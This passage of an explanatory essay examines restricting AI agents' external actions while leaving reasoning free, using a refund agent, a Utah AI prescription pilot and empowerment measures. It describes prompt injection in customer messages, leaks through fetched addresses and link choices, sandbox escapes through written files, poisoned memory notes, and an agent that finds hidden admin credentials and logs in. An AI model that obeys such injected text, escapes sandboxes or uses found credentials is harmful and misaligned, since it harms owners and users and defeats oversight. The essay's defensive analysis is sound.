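# Separating free reasoning from restricted action in AI agents

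## Agents, tools and the proposal to restrict only their actions

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and operate other programs. A chatbot that only produces text can mislead its reader, but an agent can also delete a file or spend money before anyone has read what it wrote.

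One proposal is to restrict an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The agent may think at any length, search, and run calculations, but it can change the outside world only through a few narrow operations that other software checks. A designer could keep nearly all of an agent's usefulness and remove much of its danger this way if most of the usefulness comes from working out what to do and most of the danger comes from doing it, but neither assumption is obviously true.

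### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent is a function that takes in text, and sometimes images, and outputs text. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write it as $y = LM(c)$, where $c$ is the context (everything the model receives) and $y$ is the output. The model cannot open a file or access a bank account on its own. It becomes an agent through the software that calls it, the *runtime*, which many researchers call a harness.

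Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The runtime first assembles the context from the shop's instructions, a description of the available operations and the customer's message. The model then writes text. Most of it may be reasoning: the parcel came nine days late, the shop's policy allows half the price back for lateness, the customer also mentions a cracked lid but sent no photograph. Somewhere in the output there is also a request in a fixed format, a *tool call*, such as refund(4417, 0.5, LATE). The runtime looks for such a request and parses it into the name of an operation and its arguments. If the parsing succeeds and no rule forbids the request, the runtime runs the matching *tool*, here a few lines of ordinary program that tell the payment system to return half the price of order 4417. Finally the runtime adds the result, a confirmation or an error message, to the context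 and calls the model again. With $o_t$ for the tool's result at step $t$, one turn is

$$y_t = LM(c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + y_t + o_t,$$

where the plus signs mean joining one text to the end of another. The loop stops when the model writes an answer with no request in it, or when it reaches a limit that the runtime sets on steps or cost.

If the model writes that it has issued a refund but includes no tool call, the customer gets nothing. If it requests an operation that the runtime lacks, it only gets an error. A restriction in the runtime therefore holds whatever the model writes. An instruction in the context never to refund more than half the price is much weaker, because the model will usually follow it but can still disobey. Pan and colleagues made a similar division when they moved much of the policy for running an agent from code into plain English. They kept parsers, sandboxing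 and validators in code because those need exact and reproducible behaviour.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents use code, separates the model's own abilities, such as reasoning and planning, from the tools, sandboxes and permission boundaries that a system's builders supply. A third category is the programs that an agent writes and runs while it works. These programs often serve reasoning more than action. Language models are good at proposing steps but less reliable at doing arithmetic or logic in prose, so an agent that can run a short script tends to reason better. This is why the proposal leaves both thought and computation unrestricted. It also makes the line between reasoning and acting, the subject of the next section, harder to draw than it looks.

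The runtime also affects how well an agent performs. Pan and colleagues tested one small model, gpt-5.4-mini, on the same benchmarks under different runtimes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks, it succeeded on 36.0% with a runtime written as code and on 53.9% when a general runtime followed an English version of the same policy. That gap probably overstates the effect, since other researchers had built the code version around a different model. The English version scored 73.0% on a coding benchmark, against 67.0% for the code version, and 46.3% on desktop tasks, against 47.1%. In these tests, looser control over the agent's steps sometimes raised scores and at worst lowered them slightly. But every run took place inside an isolated container, so the results are about freedom in how an agent works and don't show how much freedom it needs in the outside world.

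### What comes in and what goes out

The shop's agent reads messages from strangers. Text that someone other than the agent's user may have written is *untrusted content*. The shop is the user here, so all customer messages are untrusted. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in such text that the model follows as if its user had given it. For example, a complaint about a broken lamp might end with a claim that company policy now requires full refunds on all orders. This can work because, as the equation above shows, the runtime joins the shop's instructions, the customer's words and the tools' results into one context. Training helps models tell these apart, but nothing in the function guarantees that they will.

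Designers can intervene at several points between the model's output and the world, including the form of the request. A tool has *typed arguments* when each argument must fit a declared form. For example, a refund tool that accepts only an order number, a fraction between 0 and 1, and a code from a fixed list will reject "order 4417 and everything else she bought". A tool with typed arguments that changes something in the outside world is a *typed effector*.

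A request can have the right form and still be a bad idea, so a *monitor*, a program outside the model, allows or denies each requested action. The shop's monitor might deny any refund on an order that has not shipped. Work that needs more freedom can be done in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where programs run freely but cannot directly affect anything outside it. The refund agent could write a script there to total a customer's past orders, but the script would have no network connection for sending the total to anyone. Results leave a sandbox through a *gateway*, a controlled route across its boundary. A separate section covers the design of sandboxes and gateways.

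All of these devices concern *external effects*, which are changes that occur outside a stated boundary and that another person or program can observe or depend on. An agent's *action surface* is the full set of external effects it can request.

### The refund agent, with and without a shell

The refund agent is a useful test case because it can act only through refund(order, fraction, reason code). It may read any customer message, in any language and at any length, and reason about it for as long as the shop will pay for. It cannot write back to the customer, since a free-text reply would be another external effect. Instead, the shop's software sends a stock message that matches the reason code.

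Suppose an injection succeeds completely and the model writes whatever the attacker wants. If the runtime allows refunds only on orders placed by the account that sent the message, the attacker can use a false reason to get a full refund on their own purchases. The shop would lose $60 on a $60 order. The same trick will work for everyone who hears of it, so a thousand such orders would cost $60,000 unless a monitor caps the daily total. The shop can calculate these losses before it switches the agent on, because they depend on the refund tool, the account check and the cap, which are ordinary code that a programmer can inspect. The shop doesn't need to know how the model thinks or how easily someone can fool it.

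If the same model has the company's credentials and a *shell*, a program that runs whatever commands it receives, that sum can no longer be calculated. The agent can still issue refunds, but whoever wrote the line at the end of the lamp complaint could now ask it to copy the customer database to an outside address, pay a supplier that does not exist, or erase the backups. The base agent that Pan and colleagues describe has only one external tool, a terminal, but can use it to read and write files, run processes and start new copies of itself.

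The comparison changes two things at once. A shell raises the agent's *expressiveness*, which is how much computation it can fit into one request. The credentials raise its *authority*, which is what its requests can change or reveal, however it writes them. Agents often gain both together, and a later section separates them.

A broad set of actions also lets an agent use methods that nobody listed in advance. Pan and colleagues observed that their agents sometimes finished tasks designed for a graphical desktop through shell commands or file edits, where those gave clearer evidence of success. The refund agent lacks this flexibility. When a customer would rather have a new lid than half the money, the agent can work out that a replacement is the right remedy but has no way to send one.

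### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, calls the underlying idea *least privilege*: every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the principle also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Two of their other principles matter just as much for agents. Complete mediation means checking every access, with no way around the check, and fail-safe defaults mean denying anything not expressly permitted. A refund agent whose runtime accepts only one operation follows all three.

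The principle is often harder to apply to agents than to the kinds of programs people wrote in 1975. The author of a payroll program knows roughly which files it will need. But people often want an agent because they cannot say in advance what the job will take, so whoever sets the permissions cannot determine "the smallest set of privileges that the job requires." The refund agent avoids this difficulty because its job is narrow. For a broader assistant, the principle favors fewer privileges but does not specify how few.

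### A deployed case: acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah is a current medical example of limiting an AI system to a short list of permitted actions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the state had approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions, with physician review in three stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults in Utah can get topical treatments through an app without an office visit, but the programme excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The company says the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said that the company's clinicians handle medications that are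 not topical.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages as the company described them. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient. For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

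The review loosens over the three stages, but the system's permitted treatments stay the same unless someone amends the terms, which resemble a permission list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla twelve months of relief from some state rules. The company may not use that relief for any service outside its written proposal, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. The contract also lists who may receive patients' data, including pharmacies and treating providers where a prescription requires it. It therefore limits both what the company may do and what it may reveal, which are both part of authority as defined above.

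Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so they would have chosen differently in up to 4 in 100. The first gate requires that no serious adverse events occur, but a harm that affects one patient in 100 has about a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients. These numbers are tolerable mostly because of which drugs are on the list. A poorly chosen cream will usually cause some irritation or delay effective treatment by a few weeks. The system cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

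The pilot is not a clean test of the proposal, however, because Nolla has restricted the system's inputs to face images and structured clinical data, as well as restricting its outputs. The company also has not described the system as a language model in a loop. The problem is harder for the refund agent, which reads anything a stranger types.

Utah's legislators may soon write a similar distinction into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft bill of November 2026 sorts clinical AI by what a system does before a clinician decides. An assistive system suggests a diagnosis or drafts a note and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system carries out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews it. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats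 or prescribes without meaningful review. These definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the system's reasoning is. Nolla's software could change class between the first and second stages of its pilot even if the software stayed the same, because a physician would no longer approve its output before it reached the patient.

### Two questions

For refunds and mild acne, the value of an open-ended agent doesn't seem to depend on open-ended action, at least in cases that fit the list of permitted actions, because the hard part is judging the case and there are few possible remedies. But people chose those tasks for restriction because they suited it. An agent that repairs a company's servers may need a different action every day, and a list long enough to cover them all might restrict very little.

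In the refund case, restricting only the agent's actions limits how much money can be lost, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. But it doesn't ensure that any particular refund is correct. The agent could reject every honest complaint, or pay generously whenever a message sounded angry, without exceeding its permissions.

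## Where reasoning ends and action begins

The shop can calculate the worst losses the refund agent could cause only because the refund tool is the agent's one route to the outside world. Everything else the agent does has to stay inside, which requires a definition of "inside". Running a script that totals a customer's past orders and issuing a refund both change the contents of a computer's memory, but they differ in who can notice the change.

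Whether an event counts as reasoning or action depends on a boundary drawn around some set of programs, machines and people. An event inside the boundary is *reasoning* if nothing outside can observe it or depend on it. Otherwise it is an *action*. "Depend on" covers delayed effects, such as those of a file that no one opens until next week.

Computer security has a precise relative of this definition. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls one part of a system noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. The test is to delete events and look for a difference. Let $\alpha$ be everything that happens in a run, $a$ an outsider's attempt to observe the result, and $\mathrm{purge}(\alpha)$ the same run without the supposed reasoning. With $\mathrm{test}$ for what the outsider sees, the reasoning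 is private if

$$\mathrm{test}(\alpha, a) = \mathrm{test}(\mathrm{purge}(\alpha), a)$$

for every $\alpha$ and $a$.

No useful agent could pass a test that deletes all its reasoning and requires that the customer see no change. Without the refund agent's reasoning, the refund tool receives no request, so the customer gets no refund. Rushby's main subject is a looser rule, channel control, under which one part of a system may influence another only through named intermediaries. In the standard example, messages reach a network only through an encryption unit, except for their headers, which go through a bypass because network switches must be able to read them. For an agent, the intermediary is the typed effector, and the looser test deletes only the reasoning that no effector call follows. The refund agent can reason freely, but until its next refund goes through, the customer should see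 exactly what they would have seen without that reasoning.

Real agents are more complicated than Rushby's model. His machine always responds in the same way to the same inputs, while a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a tester would have to compare probabilities. Outsiders in his model can't measure time, but a customer can time a refund (a later section covers covert channels of this kind). Rushby also treats what the intermediaries must do as a separate problem, so a refund tool that paid anybody any amount would still satisfy channel control.

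### Moving the boundary

Suppose the refund agent runs its script in a sandbox, and the script looks up orders through a gateway to the shop's database. If the boundary surrounds only the model, running the script is an action, because the runtime outside the boundary receives the script. If the boundary surrounds the sandbox, the script's arithmetic is reasoning, but the lookup is an action because the database server receives it. If the boundary surrounds the whole company, the lookup is also reasoning, and only the refund is an action. Widening the boundary leaves fewer things outside it, so it can turn actions into reasoning but not reasoning into actions.

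A company could easily abuse this definition by drawing the line around its entire network and calling everything its agent does there reasoning, including wiping a test server that no customer relies on. The label would be correct by definition, but it supports a safety claim only if the owner can tolerate anything that might happen inside the line.

Redrawing a boundary also doesn't remove any of the agent's options. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical treatment of agents and their environments, distinguishes *committing* from *externalizing*. Committing replaces the agent's set of available acts $A$ with a subset $B$ and leaves the environment unchanged. Externalizing moves part of the agent into the environment. The proposal to restrict action requires committing, but redrawing the boundary only externalizes.

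Even people who build tools for agents have no fixed definition of "external". The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author label it "open-world" if it deals with outside entities. Its maintainers say that "external" might mean beyond the corporate network or beyond the local machine, depending on where the software runs. The labels are hints that a dishonest author can falsify, so the maintainers direct anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing.

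Sumers and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, settle doubtful cases partly by asking what the agent controls. Live Wikipedia is external because other people can edit it, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to is internal memory. Running code in an internal virtual environment is reasoning, but running the same code on an external machine is an action. Their criterion concerns what can reach the agent from outside, whereas the definition above concerns what can leave it, so the two sometimes give different answers. If a vendor refreshes the offline Wikipedia every night, the agent no longer controls it, but no one outside can tell which article the agent opens. Opening an article therefore still counts as reasoning under the definition above, even though a stranger may have written the text and an injection in it can steer the agent before it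 has taken any action.

### Seven hard cases

Each event below counts as reasoning relative to some boundary. The last column gives the condition that usually fails.

| Event | Boundary that makes it reasoning | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in a private scratchpad | The runtime, the model and whoever hosts the model | No outsider reads the text, and no later request carries it out |
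| Running code in a sandbox | The sandbox | No network route, shared file or powerful local service leads out |
| Sending a search query | The agent's owner plus the search provider | The provider neither passes the query on nor acts on it |
| Fetching a web address | The owner plus the website, or a local copy of the pages | The site keeps its logs private, or the fetching did not depend on private information |
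| Saving a note for a later session | Every session that can read the note | No other user or program reads it or relies on it |
| Writing a file | The sandbox plus every program that opens the file | Those programs work under the agent's own restrictions |
| Giving advice | The agent plus the reader | The reader judges the advice independently before acting |

Even a scratchpad, where the model writes out its thoughts before it acts, isn't private if the shop rents its model from another company, because that company receives every word. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) allows for either a remote or a local model in its account of agents, and only a local one keeps the scratchpad within the shop. Private text can also leave later, when the agent acts. *GapLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a web form with a required field that the user's materials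 don't fill. The agent searches other sources it can reach, and whatever it sees there enters its context. The website then presents optional fields as helpful to the task, and the agent fills them in. The refund tool couldn't leak a paragraph from someone's inbox this way, because it has no field that would hold one.

Reading the web is an action, although it feels like reasoning and the web's own vocabulary encourages the confusion. The HTTP standard, in a passage that the software consultancy thoughtbot quotes, calls a request "safe" if the client asks for no change on the server. The server may still change something, but the client isn't accountable for a change it didn't request. A search query changes nothing that the searcher cares about, but it tells the provider what someone wants to know. If the refund agent searches for a customer's name and the word "fraud", the provider learns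 of a suspicion that the customer doesn't know about.

When an agent fetches a page, it sends the page's address to the site, and the address can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an injection can get an agent to request an address containing a private detail, which the attacker then reads in the site's logs. A trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, so a list of trusted sites is not enough. OpenAI lets its agents fetch an address automatically only if an independent index, built without access to any user's conversations, has already recorded that exact address. For other addresses, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches in its Deep Research product.

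This stops private details from travelling inside the address, but it can't hide which public address the agent chose. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who gets a link onto a page the agent visits and then offers it a series of links on different topics. Each choice among $k$ links reveals up to $\log_2 k$ bits, so six choices among four links could tell 4,096 topics apart. On 500 questions, with four agents and three models, the attacker recovered the concepts in the user's question with an average F1 score of 0.89. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed concepts and wrong guesses.) Four existing defences changed the scores by less than 0.03, because none of the requests contained anything sensitive.

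Liang and colleagues propose a remedy that follows the definition closely. The agent fetches a fixed budget of pages without consulting the private context, then selects from a local snapshot. The site can't see this selection, so it now counts as reasoning. The attacker's score fell to 0.39. The drawback is that the agent fetches pages it may never need.

Saved notes extend the problem over time. Sumers and colleagues class writing to memory as internal, and documentation for the Model Context Protocol gives memory access as its example of a closed domain. That is right if the boundary encloses every session that reads the note. If it encloses only the current session, a later session that depends on the note is an outsider. One of Rushby's conditions for checking a system step by step is that two states that look alike to an outsider must still look alike after any further step. A saved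 note may be invisible to the later session when it is written, but it fails this condition as soon as that session loads it.

A customer's message might get the refund agent to save a note that this account's complaints are always genuine. Next week's agent may then pay in full without examining the complaint. The runtime still enforces the account check and the daily cap, but the note could do more harm if next week's agent has a broader set of tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes how a runtime can block other components from accessing parts of memory. Sumers and colleagues warn instead about agents that rewrite their own code, which could introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

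In practice, the boundary has failed most visibly when agents write files. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports ways past the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so it did not have to break the sandbox itself. Many project files that look like settings are instructions to other software, so writing one is a delayed request to run a program. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring such handoffs, and Google rated the two Antigravity cases hard to exploit. But the other vendors fixed the flaws reported to them. However often attackers succeed, writing such a file is an action unless the programs that use it run under the agent's restrictions.

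Advice is an action when its reader is outside the system's boundary, and its possible effects include anything the reader can do. Including the reader within the boundary helps only if the reader judges the advice before acting on it. Physicians do this in the first stage of the Utah acne pilot, so the software's recommendations there count as reasoning within a system that includes both the software and the physicians. If the physicians come to approve everything, the software is in effect prescribing, with a delay for their approval.

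### The Cartesian cut

The boundaries so far all run around something. Sainburg and Weinreb (2026), in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, draw a line through the agent itself. On one side is a learned core, a model whose training consists mostly of predicting text. On the other is the engineered runtime, including whatever stores the agent's memory and decides when to retry. A narrow symbolic interface of text and tool calls joins them. The name alludes to Descartes' division of mind from body, but they mean it only as a description of software. (In older writing on AI alignment, as in Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, the term refers to an agent that is wholly separate from its environment.)

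Sainburg and Weinreb contrast language models with brains, where prediction evolved to serve control and stays densely connected to the circuits that move muscles and register the results. They don't think it's a mistake that a language model learns first from records of what people did and engineers add control afterwards. Human text contains many worked solutions that would take a lot of trial and error to rediscover, and an explicit interface lets developers log, limit and check what passes through it.

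By "control" they mean setting goals, granting permissions, saving memory, deciding when to stop, recovering from errors and verifying results. Each of their three designs puts these functions in a different place.

*Bounded services* leave control with people and institutions, and the model only plans, forecasts or checks. Sainburg and Weinreb worry that the model could still gain control through its advice. A system that cannot act can shape what people believe and which options they consider, and people who rely on it may stop checking what it tells them.

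*Cartesian agents*, the common design today, divide control between the model and the runtime. Rewording a prompt template or reformatting a tool description can change their behaviour a good deal, and their errors compound over long tasks. The interface between model and runtime is also a bottleneck.

*Integrated agents* learn most of their control from the consequences of their actions. This should make them more robust where feedback is plentiful. It also makes them harder to constrain or audit, because overseers can read fewer of the variables that determine their behaviour.

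Restricting external effects does not commit a designer to any of the three. A shop could let its model decide when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from an error, and still keep the payment credentials in the runtime. Sainburg and Weinreb call their designs regions of a continuous space, but the features they bundle can also be chosen separately, and the proposal requires only that permissions stay outside the model. Their point about advice is a strong objection to systems that only give advice, which a later section discusses. It barely applies to the refund agent, which cannot write to anyone.

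### Does a narrow interface limit thought?

Sainburg and Weinreb argue that the symbolic interface restricts cognition as well as action. In a brain, signals about uncertainty, bodily state and error are continuously available to whatever selects the next movement. In a Cartesian agent, such signals can affect action only once they are expressed in words or tool arguments. Information about how confident the model is, or how it weighs trade-offs, is lost unless a designer knew it would matter and included a way to express it in the interface.

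If that is right, it is a problem for nearly all language-model agents, including those with broad powers. Shell commands are text too, so an agent with a shell and the company's credentials has to pass its thoughts through the same kind of narrow channel as the refund agent. A sandbox partly eases this limit, since an agent that can write programs and keep files there can store intermediate results in them as well as in its context.

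Narrow effectors also have drawbacks. An agent that thinks a complaint is 55% likely to be honest can express that only through a fraction and a reason code. The shop can add a field for confidence or an option to refer the case to a person, but only if someone thinks of it. The agent also gets less feedback. Sainburg and Weinreb say that models trained on records of other people's actions have poorly grounded estimates of what will work. An agent that may do only one thing has few chances to find out. Some of this is easy to fix, for example by telling the refund agent which customers complained again. For a robot hand that must adjust its grip many times a second, a short list of checked requests is probably the wrong interface.

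It is unknown how large these drawbacks are. Sainburg and Weinreb don't measure them, and they list as an open question whether keeping control outside the model caps capability. There is good evidence that interfaces matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent with commands designed for a model to use. Its developers concluded that such design choices materially shape behaviour. Pan and colleagues' scores also varied with the runtime. But an interface can suit a model better without giving it a wider action surface.

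The sensitivity to wording is a safety reason to favour hard limits on effects. A badly designed runtime can make a model look less capable than it is, and a minor fix may then let it do things that earlier tests missed. A shop that trusted its agent because it had failed to do anything dangerous in testing would have to test it again after every such fix, but the cap on refunds would still apply.

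### Will control move into the model?

Sainburg and Weinreb expect the boundary between reasoning and action to weaken. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on sequences of tool use, rewarding the successful ones. A model trained this way learns which tool to pick, when to stop, what to write down and how to recover, which programmers once had to specify in the runtime. The tool-call format may survive even as much of the control behind it moves from the runtime to the model. Some researchers would welcome that change. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) argues that true agency requires internal structures for goals, decision-making and self-regulation.

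Permissions differ from the other functions in the bundle because training alone cannot transfer them to the model. Training can teach a model when a refund is appropriate, but the model cannot issue one if the runtime blocks its request to the payment system. The model gains that control only if a person gives it the credentials. So far, developers have kept the controls that block requests outside the model. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of current agent software, lists approval, guardrail, tool and cancellation controls in Microsoft's and OpenAI's runtimes. These controls show only that developers can block requests, not that they do, since a developer can also set the approval step to accept everything.

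The drift could still weaken the restriction less directly. Training that rewards outcomes can teach a model to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks, so a loosely written refund rule becomes more dangerous as the model improves. Sainburg and Weinreb conclude that limits at the interface still help bound what an agent can do but cannot replace aligning the model itself. They also expect laboratories to sell agents bundled with their runtimes. The boundary between model and runtime would then lie inside the laboratory's product, and a shop that bought one might not be able to find out what its agent can access, let alone restrict it to refunds.

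## How to measure the breadth of an agent's possible actions

The number of tools an agent has can be a very misleading measure of its action surface, though it is the easiest to obtain. A single shell tool lets an agent do far more than a hundred typed tools that each amend one field of one kind of record. An agent can also have many actions but little control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the example of an agent that has no control over the world because its hundred actions all lead to the same result as far as it can perceive.

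*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) shows how large the distortion may be in practice. Stein classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents up to February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that drive a web browser or run arbitrary code, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. The download figure is only a rough measure of use, because it counts installations, and Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool in its package once. Human reviewers also agreed with the automatic label for generality only 72% of the time. Still, the downloads suggest that agents rely on general-purpose tools much more than the number of published tools would imply.

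The breadth of an agent's possible actions depends on at least six things: the number of distinct calls the agent can make, the information each call can carry, the states it can reach through a sequence of calls, whether anyone can undo the result, how fast it can act, and whose resources it touches. A tool can be broad in one of these and narrow in another. For example, a tool that prints shipping labels might allow millions of distinct calls, one for every address, and waste only paper, while a tool that closes customer accounts allows one call per customer, each of which might destroy years of records.

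Two tools can do the same job equally well and still differ in breadth. For example, two tools might issue the same refunds, but one might also leave the customer's account unlocked for a week. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a benchmark of how agents choose tools, gives an agent six tools for each task. All six are sufficient, but three carry more privilege than the task needs. The excess privilege comes in five kinds: higher authority, wider scope, effects that persist, a way around a safety check, and exposure of extra data.

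### Counting the refund agent's calls

Suppose the shop has 200 open orders, and its refund tool accepts four fractions and five reason codes. The agent has 200 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 possible calls. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so one call carries at most $\log_2 4000 \approx 12$ bits.

Now the shop adds a 500-character note so that the agent can explain each refund to the warehouse. With 95 printable symbols to choose from, the note can take $95^{500}$ forms, which adds

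$$500 \times \log_2 95 \approx 3{,}285 \text{ bits}.$$

To a programmer this is one more field on a form, but it multiplies the information in a call by about 275.

These figures are upper limits on what a call can convey to someone who sees it, which matters most for secrets. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits. An agent under an attacker's control would need at least five refund calls to pass one to an accomplice who could see every call, but it could fit dozens into a single note. The agent doesn't have to write the note in ordinary English, which carries much less information per character than the calculation assumes.

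Bits per call do not show what the receiving program does with them. A 500-character shell command also carries up to 3,285 bits, exactly as many as the note. The note sits in the order record until somebody reads it, whereas the shell executes the command. (A later section covers tests of shells against typed tools.)

Bits also don't measure stakes. A button that erases the shop's backups offers one bit, press or don't press, but pressing it could end the business. In the Utah acne pilot, adding isotretinoin to a list of, say, ten creams would increase the information in a prescription by only $\log_2(11/10)$, about 0.14 bits, but would introduce a risk of severe birth defects. Stein tries to measure stakes separately, using a survey that asked workers how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer. The survey describes the occupation a tool supports, not the tool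 itself. For instance, Stein found that published medical tools handle jobs like image processing and do not authorise prescriptions.

Sequences of calls need a separate count. If the shop allows one refund per order, each order ends the day either untouched or refunded at one of four fractions under one of five codes, which makes 21 possibilities. The 200 orders together have $21^{200}$ possible end states, or about 878 bits (the base-2 logarithm). If a monitor allows at most ten refunds a day, the figure falls to about 98 bits.

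| Dimension | Refund tool | Shell with the company's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct calls | 4,000 | Any text the shell accepts |
| Information per call | About 12 bits | Up to 3,285 bits for 500 characters |
| States reachable in a day | 878 bits, or 98 with a cap of ten refunds | Nobody can list them |
| Reversibility | Partial, since the shop can ask for its money back | None for leaked data or erased backups |
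| Rate | Whatever the monitor allows | Thousands of operations from one command |
| Resources touched | The shop's money | The shop's, its customers' and its suppliers' |

There is no obvious way to add up the rows. Reversibility is probably the hardest to quantify, and Stein leaves both it and the duration of an action's effects to future work.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues gave the idea of counting results a general form. In *Empowerment* (2005), a companion paper, they define an agent's *empowerment* as the most information it could send through its actions into a later state:

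$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that begins at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state after the last action. The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits that the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution $p(a^n)$ the agent could use to pick its sequence, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it tends to do. Klyubin and colleagues intended simulated creatures to increase their empowerment, on the principle "everything else being equal, keep your options open." A designer who wants to restrict an agent can limit its empowerment instead.

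When actions have predictable results, the formula reduces to a count. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the final state minus whatever uncertainty remains once one knows the actions:

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n}) = H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n).$$

If each sequence can lead to only one state, no uncertainty remains, so the last term is zero. The other term is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by choosing one sequence for each state and picking among those sequences with equal probability. With $N$ reachable states, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 N$.

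Suppose a shop has only two orders, A and B, and an agent has two turns. On each turn it can refund A in full, refund B in full, or do nothing, and the shop ignores a second refund on the same order. There are nine possible sequences but only four final states: no refund, A refunded, B refunded, or both refunded. Empowerment is therefore $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, whereas counting sequences would give $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2. An agent that picked among the nine sequences uniformly at random would convey only 1.89 bits, because the final states would not be equally likely: three sequences lead to A alone and only one leads to no refund. Empowerment is higher because it is defined as the maximum over all probability distributions on the sequences, and some of these make the four states equally likely.

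When results are partly random, empowerment is lower than the logarithm of the number of states. If the payment system loses half of all refund requests at random, an agent with one order and one turn has an empowerment of $\log_2 1.25$, or about 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if the system were reliable. This reduction makes sense for a measure of control but is awkward for a measure of danger, because an agent whose attempt to erase the backups works half the time is not much safer than one whose attempt always works.

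The result also depends on where one measures the state. Klyubin and colleagues measure it at the agent's own sensor and deliberately set aside what the agent controls from a "god's eye view". In one of their simulations, an agent moves on a grid and can push a box. With five steps and no box in reach, it can get to 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Near the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits because the agent can also determine where the box ends up. If the sensor does not detect the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent still pushes the box. A measure used for safety has to include the box. For the refund agent, $S$ should record every external effect, whether or not the agent learns of it.

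The 2005 formula also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas a language-model agent reads each result before making its next request. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which concerns people who share an environment with a robot, uses a version that suits agents better because each action may depend on everything up to that point.

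Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a related quantity from records of what agents did. They average over the actions an agent tends to take instead of maximising over those it could take, so the score reflects the agent's skill as well as its tools. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, an agent's score in a small grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the game still allowed the same moves. A shop that wants to limit the damage from a compromised agent needs to measure the maximum, since an attacker may use a tool in ways the agent never would.

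The averaged score may be more useful as an alarm. Song and colleagues hid an administrator's username and password on a page of a simulated shopping site. An agent built on GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Although the estimator had no information that logging in was important, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones (the negative value comes from the estimation method).

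The measure also failed in two tests. One model scored surprisingly high on tasks set in a copy of Reddit because 40% of its runs went to real websites outside the test. The score was wrong as a prediction of success at the task, but those runs are relevant to measuring an action surface. In a customer-service test, small models scored high by inventing invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages. This is the sensor problem again, because an error message is a new state for the agent but changes nothing for anyone else. Song and colleagues add that their measure misses influence over what other agents believe and decide.

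### How much variety does a job need?

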